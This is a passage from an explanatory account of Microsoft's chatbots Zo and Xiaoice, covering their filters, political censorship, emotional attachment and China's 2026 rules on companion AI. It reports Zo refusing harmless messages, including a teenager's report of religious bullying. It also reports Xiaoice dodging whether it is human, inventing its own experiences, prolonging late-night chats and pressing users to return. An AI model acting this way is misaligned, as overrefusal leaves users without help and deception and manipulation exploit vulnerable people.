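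Zo was also rude about Microsoft's own products. That same July it told a user "I don't even want Windows 10", explaining that it was used to Windows 7 and found it easier. OMG! Ubuntu (2017) repeated the question and got a similar, milder answer. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Zo AI Turns Its Virtual Nose Up At Windows 10* reported that Zo also preferred Windows XP to Windows 8, and in another exchange it called Windows spyware. These remarks were embarrassing but not hateful, so a filter designed for hate speech would not stop them, and Microsoft could hardly have barred its own chatbot from discussing Windows.

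Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had taken action to eliminate replies like the one about the Quran, that they were rare, and that it was pretty happy with Zo's progress. It gave no error rate. A year later, it cited more than 100 million conversations. One bad reply in every 100,000 of those would mean more than 1,000 bad replies.

Microsoft said it objected to Zo's controversial answers because they wouldn't encourage people to keep chatting. It used a similar measure for Xiaoice, conversation-turns per session (CPS), but by that measure a long quarrel about religion would count as a success. If Microsoft wanted to keep people talking, it should have been at least as worried about false refusals, since Zo sometimes responded to harmless messages by leaving the conversation.

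Stuart-Ulin had begun her tests by about the time of the BuzzFeed exchange, so Zo was probably blocking harmless messages and giving offensive replies during the same period. A stricter filter usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Zo could make both because its strict filter applied to the words users typed, while its worst reply came from its own store of language.

### The argument over remedies

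Microsoft defended the restrictions as protection against exploitation. It told Quartz that it designed Zo "to have agency to make choices" and to guide users towards subjects it could handle better. But Zo didn't refuse religious topics evenly, since it chatted readily about church. An even-handed refusal would have been reasonable, because a chatbot that can't tell whether a user is insulting someone or confiding in it may do less harm by avoiding religion altogether.

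Shortly after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became less hostile to some terms. When Stuart-Ulin wrote "Jews" or "Arabs", it now tried to change the subject before eventually leaving the conversation. Other triggers worked as before. The quick change suggests that Microsoft could adjust individual terms without rebuilding the system, and so could have fixed the worst examples earlier. The company declined to say whether Zo would ever be able to discuss these subjects.

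Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, controlled what its bots learned from users. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that its bots can remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor must approve anything a user teaches a bot before it remembers it in conversations with other users. She said that trolls from 4chan had organised several failed attempts to corrupt Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot.

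This directly addresses Tay's weakness. It would have helped less with Zo, whose remark about the Quran probably came from material that Microsoft had collected itself. Human approval would also be very slow for a system learning from 100 million conversations, unless staff approved only a small selection.

Automat, which built conversational software for businesses, tried to judge the user's intent. Its "troll models" distinguished customers who used strong language in a genuine complaint from people who swore at the bot for no reason. The bot answered those people with a stern, flat-mouthed emoji. Andy Mauro, the chief executive, said this worked really well but gave no figures. A good model of this kind ought to distinguish a bullied teenager from a troll. But it wouldn't have stopped Zo's remark about the Quran, because the user had asked about healthcare and wasn't trolling.

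Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, wanted developers to build chatbots that could talk about race. They distinguish racist talk from "race-talk", which also includes family history, music, and parents explaining to children what it means to be a person of colour in their town. A blocklist removes much of this along with the abuse. Their example is Wordfilter, a public list for Twitter bots that discards a message if any part of a word matches an entry. Its creator was willing to block "Pakistan" in order to catch a slur in its first four letters. Schlesinger and colleagues argue that this makes the country and its diaspora invisible.

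They propose three alternatives. Developers could collect varied conversations about race and train chatbots on them, so that a bot learns to discuss race respectfully before it learns from the public. They could replace the single all-purpose chatbot with a group of specialised ones, so that a bot that can't handle a topic brings in another and explains why. Researchers from different fields could also study how to adjust neural networks after finding a dangerous output, since tracing a fault is of little use if nobody can correct it.

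The paper is persuasive about what blocklists destroy, but it doesn't build or test any of these replacements. A chatbot that tries to discuss race has many more chances to say something terrible than one that changes the subject, and "Choctaw" shows how badly Zo could do even in a friendly conversation. Better training data would probably have helped, since Zo knew plenty of white electronic musicians but struggled with the names of Black hip-hop artists. It is unclear whether, with the technology of 2018, better data would have made Zo safe for teenagers. Microsoft could have made the more modest improvements of softening Zo's deflections and checking its outgoing replies without solving that problem.

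### Microsoft's guidelines and Zo's closure

In November 2018 Lili Cheng, Microsoft's corporate vice president for conversational AI, announced guidelines for responsible bots that drew partly on lessons from Zo. The guidelines ask developers to tell users when they may be talking to a bot, to admit the bot's limitations and to keep it to the job they designed it for (Microsoft, 2018). A bot that takes pizza orders, for example, should avoid race, gender, religion and politics.

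That advice works well for a pizza bot but is hard to apply to Zo, whose job was open conversation. In its training material, Microsoft calls more open conversations high-risk because they need a lot of prepared content and substantial monitoring, and it says developers should never leave moderation entirely to bots. It also tells developers to apply filters broadly at first and adjust them as they learn from users, which is roughly what Microsoft did with Zo.

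Cheng's announcement is more cautious than Zo's design was about when a person should take over a conversation from a bot. It advises developers to ask whether a situation needs a person's judgement, expertise and empathy when a bot could affect someone's job, finances, health or mental well-being. A teenager's report of religious bullying seems to qualify, but Zo had answered that message by refusing to discuss religion.

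Microsoft began shutting down Zo four months later and does not appear to have given a public reason. The chatbot stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on 1 March 2019, and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik on 7 March. It left Facebook Messenger and Samsung phones on AT&T on 19 July, and its last service, on GroupMe, ended on 7 September.

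## Xiaoice's safeguards: political topics, emotional dependence and the 2020 spin-off

Microsoft was also restricting political talk in China. In November 2016, a few weeks before Zo appeared, reporters found that Xiaoice evaded questions about subjects the Chinese state censors.

### Political questions

Su Yutong, a Chinese dissident living in Germany, asked Xiaoice about several banned topics and posted the conversations on Twitter. The website China Digital Times reported on the evasive answers, and CNN then ran its own test. According to CNN's *Microsoft’s Chinese chatbot won’t talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016), Xiaoice avoided questions about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, President Xi Jinping, the Dalai Lama and Donald Trump. When asked about the Dalai Lama, it replied, "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?"

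*Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) gives more examples from these reports. Xiaoice also avoided "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname people used to get round the censors. It replied "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab" to a question containing the words "topple the Communist Party".

Microsoft declined to comment to CNN, but a few days later it told Fortune that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics". It didn't name the topics or say whether they were political. Censorship of the Chinese web could have caused some of the evasions without any filter, because a system that mostly reuses stored sentences has few to draw on when censors have deleted posts about a subject. But the line about the screengrab reads like a reply written in advance for such questions. Trump was a less obvious taboo in China, so Microsoft may have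 barred politics in general, as it soon did with Zo.

Patrick Poon of Amnesty International told CNN that such filtering legitimised the Chinese government's efforts to make foreign companies suppress free speech. The criticism is fair, but Microsoft could hardly have kept Xiaoice on Chinese platforms without some political filter.

### The QQ episode

In August 2017 a screenshot circulated on Weibo of Xiaoice telling users of QQ, a messaging service owned by the Chinese company Tencent, "My China dream is to go to America." Xi Jinping had made the "China dream" a slogan for strengthening the nation. Tencent removed Xiaoice from QQ, along with BabyQ, a chatbot from the Chinese firm Turing Robot that had reportedly said it didn't love the Communist Party.

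The Financial Times (republished by BusinessLIVE as *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue*) and Reuters (republished by The National as *Rogue Chinese robots challenge government and artificial intelligence*) both gave a screenshot as their source for Xiaoice's remark. Reuters also described a harsher exchange in which a different bot, BabyQ, called the political system corrupt and useless, but it couldn't verify that conversation.

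The reports differ on when Xiaoice disappeared. The Financial Times found on a Wednesday that BabyQ had gone but Xiaoice was still on QQ, where it dodged a question about patriotism by saying it was having its period and wanted a rest. Tencent later confirmed to Reuters that it had taken both bots offline "to undergo adjustments". Liu's South China Morning Post article, *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, described a notice on QQ saying the service was under maintenance. Tencent most likely removed Xiaoice after the Financial Times checked. Tencent's statement to Reuters didn't mention the bots' remarks, and Liu wrote that it was unclear whether the government had ordered the removals or Tencent had censored itself.

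If the screenshot was genuine, the remark got past a filter that Microsoft had confirmed nine months earlier. The remark named no banned person or event, and blocking the phrase "China dream" would also have blocked patriotic answers. Many people could have written the same sentence as a joke, and Xiaoice may have retrieved one of those jokes.

According to Sixth Tone's late-2020 feature *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*, QQ later reinstated Xiaoice, but WeChat also removed it in 2019. One user had also complained that Xiaoice kept sending photos of scantily clad women. Li Di, the Xiaoice team's leader, refused to discuss the WeChat removal with Sixth Tone. He had told the podcast Story FM that the developers had built "an enormous filter system", which kept Xiaoice away from certain subjects, particularly sex and politics, and made it "dumber".

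Many long-term users felt betrayed by this change and said it had harmed their relationships with Xiaoice. Microsoft had designed the chatbot to make people feel attached to it, so a filter meant to satisfy regulators could also hurt users.

### One user's two months with Xiaoice

Zhou and colleagues cite one man's chats with Xiaoice as evidence of how such an attachment forms. In his first session, he asked what Xiaoice could do and whether it was human. By the sixth session, within two weeks, he was discussing a Japanese comic with it, and by the twentieth, at four weeks, he was asking what kind of boys girls like. Xiaoice had given him a nickname, and when he asked whether it had ever been in love, it said that was its little secret.

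After seven weeks, in session 42, the user was talking to Xiaoice almost every day. He said that it always answered within seconds, and it replied that it would do everything for him. When he said he had never felt that way before, it told him the feeling could start now. Two weeks later, in session 71, he told Xiaoice that a woman had just turned him down. Xiaoice claimed that someone had turned it down that day too, called him smart, cute and handsome, and encouraged him to speak up earlier next time. By then, according to Zhou and colleagues, he preferred Xiaoice whenever he needed someone to talk to.

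Judging by the session numbers, he went from about one session a day between the fourth and seventh weeks to two a day in the last fortnight, though Xiaoice's timeout may have inflated the count by splitting some long chats into several sessions. He was still pursuing a relationship with a woman, so Xiaoice hadn't simply replaced human company. But the paper doesn't say whether he had friends he would otherwise have told about the rejection, or how he was doing a few months later.

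### Microsoft's principles and its own examples

The paper's ethics section warns that Xiaoice has a "perfect" personality that no real person could match, which might give users unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction after very long use. It adds that Xiaoice can never replace a human companion and should help users build connections with other people.

The paper says users should control who learns what they tell Xiaoice. A man might happily tell friends about his frustration over a missed promotion, but he probably wouldn't tell colleagues, let alone telemarketers. Yet in its closing pages the paper praises a feature of Rinna, the Japanese version, that detects users' needs in conversation and sends them grocery coupons. It says these coupons led to far more purchases than traditional advertising, but it doesn't say whether users had agreed to this use of their chats.

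According to the paper, users should decide for themselves unless the system detects that they may harm themselves or others. The paper raises, but does not directly answer, the question of whether this exception should cover a user who isolates herself by talking only to Xiaoice. It gives the practical example of a 30-minute timeout on each session, which forces people to take small breaks. If someone starts a long chat at 2 a.m., Xiaoice can also suggest going to bed and continuing in the morning.

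The timeout evidently didn't prevent very long conversations. The paper lists these records as evidence that Xiaoice was forming long-term relationships:

| Conversation | Length | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| China, text | 29 hours 33 minutes | 7,151 |
| United States, text | 23 hours 43 minutes | 2,791 |
| Japan, text | 17 hours 7 minutes | 2,418 |
| China, voice | 6 hours 3 minutes | Not given |

The longest conversation averaged a turn every 15 seconds for more than a day, leaving the user little time to sleep. Microsoft may have introduced the timeout after these conversations, or users may have been able to resume immediately, since the paper doesn't give the length of the breaks. At that pace, a 30-minute session would contain about 120 turns, more than five times the average, so the timeout probably affected few people.

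The 2 a.m. suggestion may also have come too late for many users. Li said Xiaoice was busiest between 11.30 p.m. and 1 a.m., according to The Independent's *‘Much less demanding and more manageable’*. The other evidence about bedtime in Zhou and colleagues' paper is mixed. In session 42, Xiaoice and the man sent each other to bed. But in another chat, a woman who had recently broken up with her boyfriend opened by saying good night, and Xiaoice replied that it wasn't sleepy yet, then suggested that they both go to bed. When she later said that she really meant good night this time, it said it was almost time for good morning, and soon asked whether she sometimes felt lonely. The conversation ran to more than 30 turns. Zhou and colleagues say it helped her regain her confidence. That may be true, but a safeguard against late-night use should have helped her leave.

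The paper is also inconsistent about honesty. It says developers should never leave users unsure whether they are chatting with a person or a machine. Yet when the man in the two-month example asked "Are you human", Xiaoice told him he would know after chatting with it more, which gave him a reason to continue. When he then asked whether it was an AI chatbot, it replied "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." He probably wasn't fooled for long, since he next asked about its functions. The woman in the late-night chat said she knew Xiaoice was a bot and was still glad of its company. It is reasonable to require a chatbot to make its identity clear, but that wouldn't prevent this kind of attachment.

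### What users and critics said

Sixth Tone interviewed several users who were deeply attached to Xiaoice. Ming Xuan, a young man with a disability, had messaged it two years earlier when he was about to kill himself. It replied that it would always be there, and he credits it with saving his life. He now calls it his girlfriend. The words he quotes from the reply didn't direct him to a person who could help.

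Another user, Liu Taolei, started chatting with Xiaoice when he was 16 and called it his first love. Once, when he hadn't talked to it as usual, it sent him a message saying it was very worried and asking him to write when he was free. The message used his concern for Xiaoice's feelings to bring him back.

Some users also treated Xiaoice as a substitute for professional help. The 26-year-old woman with a virtual boyfriend told Chen that therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective, but that unloading her troubles on Xiaoice relieved a lot of pressure. Zhou and colleagues report that the software launched its 33-day comforting programme in more than 50 million sessions after detecting extremely negative feelings. They don't report how many of these users felt better.

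Li told Sixth Tone that Xiaoice wouldn't exist if the social environment were perfect, and that he meant its virtual partners only as a "rebound" for people looking for a human partner. He said 75% of its Chinese users were male and most came from small towns and villages. Chen Jing, a digital humanities scholar at Nanjing University, warned that vulnerable people could become addicted and might not understand the risks of telling Xiaoice everything. Li's explanation and her warning are compatible, since lonely people may get comfort from Xiaoice and still become easier to exploit. Interviews with devoted users can't show how common this is, or whether Xiaoice made them lonelier.

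Li said the filter system also monitored conversations for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. If a user had just been through a breakup, for example, Xiaoice would send supportive messages over the following days. The monitoring was fully automated, and he said nobody inside or outside the company could read the records. This protected users' privacy, but it also meant no staff would step in when a supportive message wasn't enough.

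Shen Hong, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how Xiaoice should respond to a man who expresses hatred of women after a rejection. Li replied that the company had no comprehensive guidelines on social values, except where crime was involved, and didn't want Xiaoice to become a "moral guardian". That restraint has some merit, but a companion designed to be sympathetic can easily end up agreeing with such a man, and a filter for sex and politics wouldn't necessarily block such replies.

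### The spin-off and Microsoft's later chatbots

Li no longer spoke for Microsoft when he answered these questions. In July 2020 Microsoft turned Xiaoice into an independent company, saying this would speed up local innovation and improve the commercial side of the business. Microsoft kept a stake. Harry Shum, the former Microsoft executive who had co-written *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, became chairman, and Li became chief executive. The new company had to decide how to apply the safety principles that Microsoft's engineers had published.

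The spun-off company also had to attract investors and customers. In August 2020 it let people design virtual partners, choosing their name, gender, appearance and personality. That November it raised hundreds of millions of yuan, and by then its technology had earned more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) from services such as virtual assistants and financial analysis. Chen Jing thought the company had a reason to prolong conversations, since users' chats improved the technology it sold. Li has since founded another company, Nextie.

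Estimates of Xiaoice's size after the spin-off depend on which users are counted. In 2021 Chen reported 150 million users in China, while The Independent gave 10 million active users there. Both figures are far below the 660 million that Microsoft had claimed worldwide. The active-user figure is probably the better guide to how many people might have come to rely on Xiaoice.

Microsoft was more cautious about persona in its later products. In February 2023 its search chatbot, Bing Chat, used the name Sydney, declared its love for a New York Times reporter and became hostile to other users in long conversations. Microsoft then limited sessions to five turns, though it soon relaxed the limit. It had once celebrated Xiaoice's average of 23. Xiaoice had also claimed that someone had turned it down too, but in August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that developers should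 avoid making chatbots seem conscious and should build AI for people rather than AI that appears to be a person.

### China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI

The Chinese government has now turned some of these principles into legal duties. On 10 April 2026, the country's internet regulator and four other departments issued rules for AI services that offer lasting emotional interaction in a humanlike manner (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

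The first prohibition is political and covers inciting subversion of state power and going against "core socialist values", among much else. Companies therefore now have an explicit duty to filter the kind of content that Microsoft wouldn't discuss in 2016. Newer rules on dependence bar providers from flattering users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or encourage addiction.

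| Issue | Xiaoice, 2018–2020 | Rules since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long use | 30-minute session timeout | A reminder after every two hours of continuous use |
| Identity | A principle of never confusing users | A duty to tell users they are talking to AI, with further reminders if they show signs of dependence |
| Leaving | Could suggest bed at 2 a.m. | Must stop promptly on request, without prolonging the chat |
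| Suicide risk | Automatic monitoring and supportive messages | Must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Children | Attracted many minors | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; parental consent for other companion services under 14 |

On paper, Xiaoice's timeout was stricter than the new reminder, which a user can ignore. The rule on leaving goes further than anything in Microsoft's ethics section, but it applies to requests to exit, and a company could argue that "good night" isn't one. The biggest change concerns suicide risk. Providers must now collect an emergency contact and notify that person when a user's life is in danger. Someone like Ming would be more likely to reach a person who could help, but some users may confide less if they know the software can alert their family.

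The ban on making addiction a goal will be harder to enforce. Microsoft never described conversation-turns per session (CPS) as a measure of addiction, and a company today could pursue long conversations while calling them a sign of satisfaction. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, makes a similar point in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong [钟], 2026), an article from the overseas edition of People's Daily. He says that adding pop-ups and a mode for minors doesn't prove that a platform has met its duty, because regulators must also ask whether the product's design encourages people to keep interacting.

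Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment that covers how long people use them. Xiaoice's 2021 user numbers would easily have met this threshold. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or 0.2% of what Xiaoice had earned by late 2020, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service.

Zhong found that several companion apps had already started requiring adult users to register with their real name, identity number and an emergency contact, and that some barred minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, reported for the Associated Press that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had shut down companion services. One user, 24-year-old Li Linlin, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when he disappeared.

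Xiaoice's users had feared the same loss when WeChat removed it in 2019. The rules require companies to tell users before closing a service or, if that is impossible, to announce the closure promptly, but they don't require further support for people who are already attached. ByteDance directed its former users to another of its apps, where they could create AI characters and stories, but Li Linlin said it wasn't the same.
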